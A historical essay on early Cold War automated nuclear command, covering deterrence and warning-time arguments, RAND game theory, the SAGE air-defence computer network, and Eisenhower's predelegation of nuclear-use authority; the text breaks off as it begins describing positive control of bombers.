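# Automated nuclear command, war-game machines and doomsday devices: early Cold War ideas and their later record

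## Nuclear deterrence, warning time and the first military computers

Automated nuclear command is the use of computers and other machines to detect a nuclear attack, plan the response and control the weapons used in it. It began in the United States in the decade after the Second World War, when the Air Force connected radars to digital computers for defence against Soviet bombers. It later spread to missile warning and war planning. Meanwhile, mathematicians, strategists, officers and novelists debated whether a machine that did exactly what its builders had told it to do might start a nuclear war, or lose one.

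The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Its yield, the energy it released, was about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of the chemical explosive TNT. A hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can have a far larger yield. The first American thermonuclear device, tested in 1952, yielded about 10 megatons, nearly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in 1953.

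Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he wrote that five half-megaton weapons with an average accuracy of two miles might kill half the population of a city of 900,000 if the inhabitants had no shelters.

### Deterrence and the second strike

No air defence was likely to stop every bomber carrying such a weapon, so US policy came to rest on deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable damage in return. Many writers in the 1950s assumed that deterrence followed more or less automatically once both sides had hydrogen bombs. *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a classified RAND staff report, had already disputed this. It argued that deterrence depended on the forces that would survive an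 attack. The size of a bomber fleet beforehand mattered little, because one atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern jets on the ground.

A first strike opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is one a country delivers after absorbing a first. A force that is formidable in a first strike may be nearly useless for a second. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even with ten thousand missiles the Russians would be mad to attack an America that had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter examined this claim by assuming that each bomber was at a separate site, in a shelter that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater itself. He still put a bomber's chance of surviving at around one in a million.

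Survival was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. The owner also had to be able to afford the force and run it for years without accidents or false alarms. After an attack, somebody had to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The surviving weapons then had to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences and destroy targets that might lie under thick shelter. Missile submarines were well suited to surviving an attack, but getting orders to them was difficult because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the centres that transmitted it.

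A nuclear force that cannot survive an attack is still dangerous because it can strike first. RAND's analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union, facing a large but unprotected American fleet, could win only by striking first, so the fleet would invite the attack it was meant to prevent. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, argued that a government that stands to lose its weapons on the ground must act within minutes of an alarm or risk being unable to act at all. Its opponent knows this and so has a reason to hurry too. If neither side gained anything by striking an hour sooner, both could wait for better evidence. Schelling said that war is caused by decisions rather than accidents, and an accident becomes dangerous when people must decide how to respond before they can find out what happened.

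### From hours to minutes

How long a government can wait before responding to an attack depends on how early it learns of it. Against bombers, it could have hours of warning. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, describes the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of 57 main radar sites across the far north of North America. Its planners wanted at least two hours' notice of a supersonic bomber raid over the Arctic. The Air Force took possession of the line in August 1957. Less than two months later, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to North America.

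An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) would take an estimated 33 to 46 minutes to arrive from the Soviet Union, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study. Warning time would be shorter, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it climbs into the beam. BMEWS, the chain of missile-warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain, was expected to give 15 to 37 minutes' warning, and planners used the lower figure. Wainstein and colleagues report that infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, later raised the possibility of perhaps 27 minutes' warning of missiles crossing the pole. For missiles fired from submarines near the coast, the radars that the United States developed in the 1960s gave three to seven minutes.

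The estimates behind this urgency were often poor. Intelligence credited the Soviet Union with the ability to launch 100 ICBMs by 1960, as Ray records, but satellite photographs soon showed that the real force was far smaller. That weakens the case for panic in 1960, although the missiles' flight times were just as short.

In the early 1960s, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which held the long-range nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, kept half its bombers on ground alert, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. As many as 200 aircraft could take off in the busiest minute of a launch. A bomber can take off on weak evidence of an attack, with orders to turn back unless told to continue. Because a missile cannot be dependably recalled, Wohlstetter expected the decision to fire one to require much clearer evidence, take longer, and be less likely to come at all.

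Fifteen minutes was not enough time for people to gather reports by telephone and plot them by hand. The USAF Historical Division concluded that the Air Force's manual command system never gave commanders the data they needed to decide how to use their forces in a fast-moving crisis. Missile warning also required calculations faster than any staff could manage. A computer was to take a few fixes on the position of each missile in a raid soon after launch, work out its path and predict its point of impact to within 300 miles.

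### Stored programs and feedback

The computers that could do this were new. Earlier calculating machines often needed rewiring for each new job. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so operators can change its task by loading a different program. The program can branch depending on a result it has just computed, and it can change stored values that govern what it does later. The same general design could therefore track aircraft, predict where a missile would land, or simulate a war. SAGE, the computer network for North American air defence, was the first major military use of stored-program computers.

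Engineers also had a second, older idea, feedback, in which information about a system's results returns to its controls so that its next action depends on how the last one turned out. A thermostat works this way. So does an anti-aircraft gunner who sees shells burst behind an aircraft and aims further ahead. Negative feedback reduces the error, but it depends on accurate, timely measurements, because a correction based on stale information can make the error worse. In positive feedback, each change produces further change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl.

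### Always and never

Governments wanted a nuclear command system to prevent unauthorised launches as well as act quickly. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux defines the requirements as weapons that always launch when ordered and never launch without proper authorisation. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan credits the phrase "always/never" to Peter Feaver and writes that demanding both amounts to asking military commands for the impossible.

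A measure that serves one requirement tends to weaken the other. If local commanders have the power to fire, an enemy cannot prevent retaliation by destroying Washington, but more people could fire by mistake. A coded lock stops a rogue crew from arming a bomb, but it also stops a loyal crew if the code fails to arrive. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) addresses both requirements. It recommends scattering B-47 bombers to more airfields in an emergency and keeping some B-52s in the air. It also recommends locks with coded combinations, because the weapons were becoming more numerous and more dispersed.

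General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the late 1950s, emphasized "always". Wainstein and colleagues quote his view that nuclear operations had to be "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible". By "automatic" he meant that commanders would carry out a fixed plan with as little reliance as possible on communications after the war had begun, not that computers would execute it.

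Warning sensors have a similar difficulty. In a 1958 test, SAC aircraft crossed the DEW Line 73 times, and the main search radars picked up every flight. The automatic alarm on those radars also went off about 9,750 times during the test, and 14 per cent of these alarms were judged genuine. Suspected causes of the false alarms included cloud formations, ice and electronic interference. Another type of radar on the line gave as many as four false alarms a minute, and its operators stopped trusting it. Engineers can make an alarm less sensitive, but it will then sometimes miss an aircraft.

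Schelling thought that a force able to react within fifteen minutes might be a strong deterrent, but that every alarm would leave its owner with an awful choice between firing at once, which might start a war by mistake, and waiting, which might lose the force. Better radar did not remove the choice, since the person in charge might prove "too indecisive, or too wise, to act with the alacrity of an electronic computer". Schelling preferred to spend money on weapons that could survive an attack without warning. On this view, keeping bombers airborne might cause more crashes but could still lower the danger of war, because a country with part of its force safely in the air has less reason to act on the first ambiguous signal.

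### Minimax, and a game it does not fit

RAND's analysts often approached such choices through game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Williams's *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954) introduced the subject to general readers. *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value* (Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1949) studied attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Each side knows the other's capacities but not its choice.

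A much smaller example shows the method. A defender has ten bombers at a large base and four at a small one, and enough guns to protect one base. An attacker can raid one base, destroying all the bombers there if it is unguarded and half if it is guarded.

| Bombers destroyed | Defender guards large base | Defender guards small base |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker raids large base | 5 | 10 |
| Attacker raids small base | 4 | 2 |

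The defender looks for the worst result in each column. The defender can lose at most 5 bombers by guarding the large base and 10 by guarding the small one. The minimax choice, which makes the maximum loss as small as possible, is therefore to guard the large base. The attacker wants the minimum loss to be as large as possible, and so raids the large base, which destroys at least 5 bombers, because raiding the small base might destroy only 2. Both calculations give 5, and neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

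If both bases held ten bombers, an opponent who guessed a fixed choice could exploit it. Each side would do best to choose at random with equal odds, for an average loss of 7.5 bombers. John von Neumann, who helped set out the design of the stored-program computer, proved in 1928 that every finite two-person zero-sum game has a solution of this sort if the players may randomise.

Somebody has to supply the numbers the method requires. It also assumes that the two sides want exactly opposite things, which is not true of nuclear powers, since they would both lose heavily in a war. Schelling analysed that situation in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). The paper opens with a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, yet each may shoot for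 fear that the other is about to.

In Schelling's illustration, peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5; if both attack, both get 0. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the opponent will attack regardless, through error or madness, holding back is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.7, while attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Attacking becomes the better choice when that chance exceeds 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, for example, attacking is worth 0.2 and holding back 0.1.

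Schelling found that fear does not build up gradually between calculating players who both know these probabilities. Either the original risk is small enough for both to hold back, or it is large enough that both attack. Fear builds gradually only when the players act out of nervousness, through positive feedback that involves no machine. One side's fear makes it more likely to shoot, which frightens the other side, and that frightens the first side more.

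### Warning, advising, guiding and deciding

People who argue about "the computer" in nuclear command often mean different jobs. A machine *warns* when it reports that an attack may be under way, as the BMEWS computers did when they forecast areas of impact. If the warning is wrong, it misleads people who still have a decision to make. A machine *advises* when it compares courses of action and ranks them. Its advice may be terrible even if its arithmetic is perfect, because the ranking depends on what its programmers chose to count. That kind of mistake can be harder to spot than a false radar track.

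A machine *guides* when it steers a weapon that people have already chosen to use. SAGE computers directed interceptors towards bombers in this way, and a missile's guidance system does something similar in flight. A machine *decides to fire* when its inputs trigger a launch that no person has to approve. Deciding in this sense doesn't require intelligence. A tripwire attached to a mine does it, while a sophisticated computer that only displays a recommendation does not. The distinction can be unclear in practice, because an officer with three minutes, one screen and no other source of information may have the formal power to refuse but very little basis for doing so.

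Schelling imagined a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device certain to provoke total war. Its owner sets it running, tells the Russians the odds that it will go off on any given day, and shows them that nobody can stop it until they meet the owner's demands. Schelling meant it as an ideal form of threat, and added in a footnote that the more automatic the mechanism, the less incentive the enemy would have to test the owner's intentions in a war of nerves.

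## SAGE: computers in the air defence of North America, 1950–1963

On 3 September 1949, a US Air Force weather aircraft landed in Alaska with filter papers that had collected radioactive dust east of the Kamchatka Peninsula. Tests showed that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, about three years before American intelligence expected one. Soviet bombers could already reach the United States across the Arctic, and the radars meant to detect them were left over from the Second World War.

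George Valley, an associate professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used his seat on the Air Force's scientific advisory board to visit a radar station. According to a history by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, he was alarmed to find old equipment, operators with very little training, and radios that a nuclear explosion would disrupt. Valley wrote to the board's chairman in November, and by mid-December the Air Force had put him in charge of a committee of eight scientists.

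The committee found that the air defences were weakest against low-flying aircraft. A radar cannot detect aircraft below its horizon. A bomber crossing the Arctic at high altitude could detect the radars before they detected it, then drop beneath their beams. It would need to fly low for only about a tenth of the journey, so it would lose little range. The only remedy available in 1950 was to build many radars close together, which would produce far more reports than people could combine by hand. The committee wanted to send all the reports to one computer that worked in real time, fast enough to keep up with the aircraft.

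Valley telephoned computer manufacturers, who dismissed him as a crackpot, but his own campus, MIT, had a suitable machine called Whirlwind. Jay Forrester's group had started building it to run a flight simulator for the Navy, which was about to drop the project. Whirlwind then had only five words of working memory. In September 1950, a radar at Hanscom Field, near Boston, picked up a passing aircraft and sent its signal over a telephone line to Whirlwind, which displayed the result on its monitor.

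Whirlwind was still too unreliable for a national defence system, mainly because the tubes that stored its data often failed. In 1953 Forrester's group replaced them with magnetic-core memory, which stores each binary digit in a tiny magnetised ring. The average time between memory failures rose from two hours to two weeks.

### The argument over air defence

MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to develop the system, but the Air Force had not yet agreed to buy it. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) quotes Valley's later remark that anyone who thought SAGE was accepted "because of its excellence alone" was a potential customer for the Brooklyn Bridge.

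*The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official history, reports that in the summer of 1952 a group of scientists at Lincoln Laboratory concluded that existing and planned defences would destroy at best 20 per cent of attacking bombers. They thought a concentrated effort and some expected breakthroughs might raise the figure to 60 or 70 per cent. The group also played war games. *Fortune* magazine reported that the strongest advocates of air defence had drafted the tactics of both sides, and one participant commented that they showed a fine grasp of electronics but lost the simulated war.

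General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defence that could stop 25 per cent of attackers was highly capable. The Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. Vandenberg thought that large sums spent on a better defence would come out of the bomber force, which he saw as the country's real protection. The comparison with 1940 was weaker than it looked, since losses of that size wore down an air force that had to return night after night, while a nuclear attack might need only one raid. But this also counts against the scientists, because if the defence destroyed 70 of 100 bombers, the other 30 could still devastate the cities they reached.

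The Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 ended most of the opposition inside the Eisenhower administration. In October the National Security Council approved a programme of improvements, estimated to cost $20 billion over five years, that included automatic data handling. The Air Force had already chosen MIT's design over one from the University of Michigan, which its own Air Defense Command preferred for use against bombers. The general who announced the choice declined to give the reasons. The Michigan system would have left control of the fighting to about 25 local centres, while the MIT system put it in fewer than ten.

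### One aircraft through the system

The completed design divided the country into sectors, each with a direction centre where more than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen worked with a large computer, the AN/FSQ-7. *Sage*, a 1957 paper by three of the system's designers, Everett, Zraket and Benington, explains most of the steps a centre would take to deal with an unknown aircraft off the coast.

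When a long-range radar picked up an aircraft, equipment at the radar site converted the echo into a digital message. An ordinary voice-quality telephone line carried the message to the direction centre at 1,300 pulses a second, without anyone having to read it or pass it on. Equipment there stored it on a rotating magnetic drum with a time mark, because the computer might not get to it for several seconds.

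The computer then placed reports from different radars on a single map. It calculated the aircraft's position and velocity and stored them as a track, which it updated as new reports came in. People supervised this work and could start tracks themselves. Each sat at a console with a 19-inch screen that the computer refreshed every two and a half seconds. Some had a light gun, a hand-held light sensor shaped like a pistol. When the operator pointed it at a spot on the screen and pulled the trigger, the sensor registered the flash as the electron beam redrew that spot, which allowed the computer to identify the selected position.

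Next, someone had to decide whose aircraft it was. The computer processed flight plans sent by teletype and displayed the relevant information, but Everett and colleagues list identification, along with committing weapons, among the "tactical judgments" that required an operator. The computer showed predicted interception points, the state of the weapons and the weather at the airbases. An officer chose what to send, and could select both the target and the weapon with the light gun, according to the encyclopedia article *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense* lists the choices as interceptor aircraft, the Air Force's BOMARC missiles and the Army's Nike missiles.

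After that order, the computer took over again. It calculated the course to the target and radioed guidance to the interceptor, correcting it as both aircraft moved. In an early trial, Whirlwind sent commands directly to the autopilot of a B-26 bomber standing in for an interceptor. The pilot sighted the target and let the autopilot finish the interception. If the target crossed into another sector, the computer automatically passed the track to the neighbouring centre. Crews reported the result of an interception so that the centre could decide whether to send more weapons.

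*SAGE Defense Operation*, a 1956 article in Popular Electronics, said that the system itself determined the best assignment of weapons and directed those weapons until the attacker was shot down. The article described the guidance fairly but left out the officer who committed the weapon.

### BOMARC

BOMARC was a winged missile that could fly a few hundred miles to intercept a bomber. A person in the direction centre selected the target and ordered the launch. SAGE then steered the missile by radio for most of the flight, and its own radar took over for the final approach. The first version, BOMARC A, could carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the longer-range BOMARC B carried only a nuclear one. A nuclear explosion could destroy a bomber even if the guidance was somewhat inaccurate.

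A computer was therefore guiding a nuclear weapon in flight, although it had no part in the decision to use one. Permissions that Eisenhower granted in advance determined whether an air-defence commander could order the use of nuclear weapons without first asking the president.

Feedback in the guidance loop made some errors fairly harmless. Everett and colleagues point out that most of the computer's calculations ran repeatedly, so a passing fault would usually correct itself on the next cycle. A wrong identification was more serious. If an operator marked a friendly airliner as hostile, new radar reports would only help the computer guide a weapon to it more accurately. An interceptor pilot might still see the airliner and notice the mistake, but BOMARC was an unmanned missile and had no such check.

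### Size, delays and cost

Each direction centre was a windowless concrete blockhouse with two identical computers, one running the air defence and the other on standby. Together they contained almost 60,000 vacuum tubes, weighed 250 tons and filled a floor. The active machine sent changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute, so that operators would hardly notice a switch between them. Lincoln Laboratory reports that both machines were down at the same time for an average of less than four hours a year.

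The computer's original main memory held 8,192 words, or about 32 kilobytes. The air-defence program had 75,000 instructions, far too many to fit, so the computer stored them on magnetic drums and loaded one block at a time. Programming was a new trade, and it determined how fast the whole project could proceed. In June 1956 Lincoln Laboratory admitted that it was nearly a year behind with the master program because it lacked programmers and time on the test computer. Planners had once hoped to open the first sector, New York, in January 1957, but it began operating on 26 June 1958.

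In late 1953 the Air Defense Command wanted 46 direction centres for about $1.1 billion, but the plans kept shrinking. The historian Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, counts only 22 completed installations, including one in Canada and three with an adjoining combat centre to command several sectors. Lincoln Laboratory gives 24 direction centres, but may be counting computers, since IBM built 24 AN/FSQ-7s and at least one went to programmers in California.

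Estimates of the total cost differ much more. McMullen's *Command and Control Planning* records that Air Force planners in 1958 expected to spend $2.195 billion through the 1964 fiscal year. Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion for the whole project. In 1956, members of a congressional committee were astonished to hear that the telephone lines alone might cost more than $200 million a year. A bulk rate from the telephone company later reduced the estimate to about $148 million.

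### How well it worked

The best results came from the Cape Cod System, a small working model that Lincoln Laboratory built around Boston. In eight tests between November 1955 and January 1956, 50 aircraft attacked the city. The defenders sent up 62 interceptors, and 24 succeeded. Later raids used as many as 32 fast B-47 bombers, which flew close together and crossed paths to confuse the tracking. By 1957 the system could achieve an interception rate of almost 100 per cent, provided the raid did not require more interceptions than it could direct at once.

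That is good evidence that a computer could track aircraft and bring interceptors to them, but weaker evidence of how SAGE would have performed in a war, because a mass raid was most likely to exceed its capacity. Lincoln Laboratory had found in 1956 that the production computer lacked the memory to follow as many aircraft as the specification required. Air Force officers who wanted to delay the programme said it could follow only 100 tracks instead of the specified 400. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, wanted to install the computers anyway because he thought even a degraded SAGE would be a vast improvement on plotting by hand. The Air Force planned to fit larger memories later.

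Another worry was jamming, in which an attacker transmits radio noise to hide aircraft from radar. SAGE also depended on long communication lines. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft forces, warned in December 1955 that the system would be "dangerously sensitive" to jammed radars and disrupted communications. The warning was plausible, but it was also partly meant to help the Army in a dispute between the services. Mickelsen wanted Army batteries to choose their own targets, and the Army wanted to protect its own control system, Missile Master. The Secretary of Defense settled the dispute in June 1956 by giving SAGE control of all the weapons while letting the Army keep Missile Master to relay the orders. Engineers then found that the two systems sent data at different speeds and would need a converter.

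The historian Paul Edwards later wrote that SAGE was easily jammed and that its testers had fudged realistic trials to hide the flaws. Volmar thinks Edwards got some facts wrong but was right in his general criticism.

The most damaging objection to SAGE was that a handful of missiles could cripple the defences before any bombers arrived. The system could not detect ballistic missiles, and its blockhouses were conspicuous and unprotected. The Air Defense Command proposed putting faster, transistorised computers in underground "super combat centers", and the Air Force approved the idea in February 1959. After arguments about their cost and number, the Air Force cancelled all of them in March 1960.

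In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, asked whether to keep SAGE as it was, supplement it or close it. Although the United States had spent billions on directing an air battle, the Pentagon's research office recommended keeping SAGE "only as a pre-battle system" and moving money into a back-up more likely to survive.

A history in the National Security Archive's collection dates the completion of the basic system to December 1961, when the Sioux City centre opened. By the time the Canadian centre opened in 1963, the Air Force had shut five others. The large bomber raid that SAGE was built to meet had become less likely because the Soviet Union had invested in missiles. McMullen nevertheless judged that SAGE made surveillance of North American airspace much more efficient. Six centres stayed open until 1983.

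### Attacks on magnetic tape

Large exercises with real bombers were expensive, so SAGE crews needed a way to train on simulated raids. Each AN/FSQ-7 computer had magnetic tape units that could supply simulated inputs and record a summary of what the system did. Operators could use a taped raid to practise tracking, identification and the choice of weapons without any aircraft flying. The direction centre had separate rooms for training and simulation, and the Air Force set aside a centre near Kansas City mainly for training and software work.

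The first simulations at Cape Cod reproduced live tests. From 1955 Lincoln Laboratory mixed recorded flights with recorded clutter, the unwanted radar echoes from hills, weather and the like, to create combat situations that had never occurred. Outsiders doubted that these were realistic. Lincoln Laboratory maintains that the results showed they were, and the Air Force eventually accepted simulation as a valid part of testing and training. But the recordings came from American aircraft in American exercises, so they could reproduce a crowded radar screen very well and still be a poor guide to what Soviet crews would do.

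RAND had already developed a training system for the older manual network, which was one reason the Air Force hired it to do most of the SAGE programming. Within about two years the division doing the work had a thousand employees, more than the rest of RAND. The division became a separate company, the System Development Corporation, which was still earning money from air-defence training in the early 1970s.

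### What "semi-automatic" meant

Everett and colleagues used "semi-automatic" to describe a division of labour. The computer was better at collecting and remembering thousands of reports and at repeating calculations quickly. People were better at recognising certain patterns and at judging what an aircraft was and whether to send a weapon after it. The designers wrote that many tasks "are better performed by the man", comparing the operators with "our present computers". They based their argument on what people and computers could do in 1957, not on a rule that a person must always approve the use of force, so a better computer could weaken it.

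The operator's judgement also depended on the computer. The computer filtered each operator's display to suit their job, and it could show urgent information without an operator requesting it. Operators entered instructions by pressing buttons, and if the computer rejected one, a small second screen could show why.

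## Advance authority to use nuclear weapons and the recall of bombers, 1955–1960

A SAGE officer could use a light gun to commit a weapon to a target, but only the president could authorise the use of a nuclear warhead, and Soviet bombers might reach their targets before anyone could find him.

In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of MIT, asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" to avoid the delay, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of the air defences. It thought the danger to people on the ground was slight, because the warheads were fairly small and would explode at high altitude. Even if the air defences fired all of them, the combined yield would be about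 that of one strategic bomb.

In what historians call predelegation, the president authorises named commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies. Dwight Eisenhower allowed for it on 15 March 1956, when he approved NSC 5602/1, a statement of basic security policy. (The NSC, or National Security Council, is the president's committee of senior officials on defence and foreign affairs.) The policy left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. After considering a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Eisenhower approved an extra sentence, reproduced in The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President."

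On 18 April 1956 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons against air attack over the United States, its territories and the identification zones off its coasts. The authorisation was supposed to be secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, the air-defence commander, told *U.S. News and World Report* that he could use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft without asking anyone. Few people noticed until the *New York Times* reported on the interview a year later. The Pentagon then tightened its rules on discussing the subject.

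By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Joint Chiefs told air-defence units around Florida to use only conventional warheads unless there were signs of a wider attack. General John Gerhart, who commanded NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, pointed out that most sites for the Army's Nike-Hercules missile had no conventional warheads. The Pentagon found that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. Washington could still narrow the advance authority in a crisis, but many units had few conventional warheads because the services had long planned to use nuclear ones.

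### The authorisation of May 1957

According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower thought that advance authority to fire on military targets well away from civilians, as in air defence, was "a very much less serious matter" than authority to attack a country. On 22 May 1957 he nevertheless approved a much broader authorisation, which the Pentagon and the State Department then had to turn into instructions for commanders. Its main provisions, with the limits that they and Eisenhower later added, were as follows.

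| Emergency | What a commander could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Air or sea attack on the United States | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers | Only in US territory, coastal zones and nearby waters |
| Major attack on US forces abroad or at sea | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces | Agreements with the host country; no automatic attack on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |
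| Nuclear attack on the United States | Retaliate against the country responsible | Proof of the attack; no contact with the president or a successor |

*Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a version from that February that ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks. It required commanders to use no more weapons than they needed and to report to the president immediately.

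John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, received mixed advice on advance authority and was unsure about it himself. His aides Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, recommended that he accept it for the head of SAC in case a nuclear attack cut off contact with the president. Dulles still had objections when he met Eisenhower and defence officials on 27 June 1958. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, recounts that Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel US forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

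Eisenhower was also worried. He said that giving the power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. The meeting established that commanders defending US forces on foreign soil would have to respect any agreement with the host government.

### What counts as an attack?

James Lay, the NSC's executive secretary, reviewed the draft instructions in September 1958. His *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* quotes the draft's definition of an attack as a "major hostile assault" that posed an immediate and vital military threat. But one of the draft's examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American harbour underwater. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern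 country instead. He also noted that a commander "defending" his forces could fire long-range weapons into Soviet territory, which would be hard to tell apart from retaliation.

Eisenhower raised similar difficulties at a meeting on 19 December 1958, according to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He asked whether, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as exactly the type of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. He said there was an "infinite variety of conditions". Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, answered that the paper set out only principles and that each commander's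 separate instructions would deal with such cases. Eisenhower did not pursue the point but kept the paper for further study.

The permission applied even if the enemy had not used nuclear weapons first. Gordon Gray, the president's national security adviser, confirmed at the same meeting that it covered any attack that threatened to destroy US forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies overran American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, for example, the US commander in Europe could reply with nuclear weapons. This fitted NATO plans of the period, which called for early nuclear use in a major European war.

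On 2 November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor, that he did not want the wording to give anyone "license" to use nuclear weapons. He asked to approve any further guidance himself and told Gates to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions.

### What the commanders received

Eisenhower kept revising the main instructions, which are dated from 28 January 1959 to 12 May 1960. Those who received authority included the heads of SAC, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. The National Security Archive (2001) adds that the secretary of defense could also order retaliation if nobody could reach the president or a successor. The 1957 authorisation allowed delegation no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Eisenhower later insisted that his specific approval be required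 for any delegation to commanders at that level, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe.

The separate orders to each commander emphasized lost communications. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs warned that nobody should assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority would lapse as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor. Retaliation required that an attack had "in fact" occurred and that officers had confirmed it by procedures the president had approved.

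The order to the Atlantic commander is more troubling. The version in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires him to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and to use them all. If he established that communications were impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that Eisenhower had wanted it to be very clear that a commander "knew in fact" of such an attack. Failed communications are much weaker evidence of an attack than Eisenhower had wanted. The missing passages may contain further safeguards, and the surviving copy may be a draft that a later order replaced.

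Much of the text is still secret, including whole pages of the orders to individual commanders and parts of the main instructions. Burr writes that the Defense Department apparently objected to a full release in 2001 because some passages related to current war plans. This makes it hard to say how much latitude the commanders had. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, and Johnson approved a very similar version in 1964.

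### Why civilians accepted the risk

The political scientist Peter Roman called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger". He asked why civilian leaders had willingly given up some of their control over nuclear weapons and accepted greater danger.

Eisenhower knew of the danger. Another *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, from the Office of the Historian, records a discussion about the custody of large weapons with John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, in which Eisenhower recalled the old fear that a military man "acting without civil restraint" might start a war. Burr thinks he went ahead partly because he had great confidence in his senior commanders. He also doubted that Soviet leaders would choose to destroy themselves, so he did not expect anyone to need the instructions.

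General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, explained the arrangement to Kennedy on 19 January 1961. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) quotes its other purpose as ensuring that the United States "could not be caught by surprise". Eisenhower also wanted to make sure the president could be reached. By 1957 an aide was carrying a locked satchel for him. Burr (2025) writes that it came to hold documents authorising the emergency use of nuclear weapons, but these would not help if the president and vice president were both dead.

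This explains why Eisenhower wanted retaliation to be possible without him. It is less convincing as an account of deterrence, because the Soviet government was not supposed to know about the advance authority. A Soviet planner could therefore still believe that destroying Washington would prevent an American reply. Schelling's black box, by contrast, worked only if its owner explained it to the other side. Dulles's fears about the allies were a good reason to keep the authority secret, but doing so lost some of its deterrent effect.

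### Positive control

Permission to retaliate was of little use to SAC if a surprise attack destroyed its bombers on the ground. In 1958 the Air Force chief of staff, General Thomas White, complained to the Joint Chiefs about poor warning, slow decisions and SAC's lack of authority to launch its alert force. He proposed a procedure called "fail safe" in a paper that the Office of the Historian published as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. The government soon renamed the procedure "positive control".

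Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the procedure for the public. It worked roughly like this:

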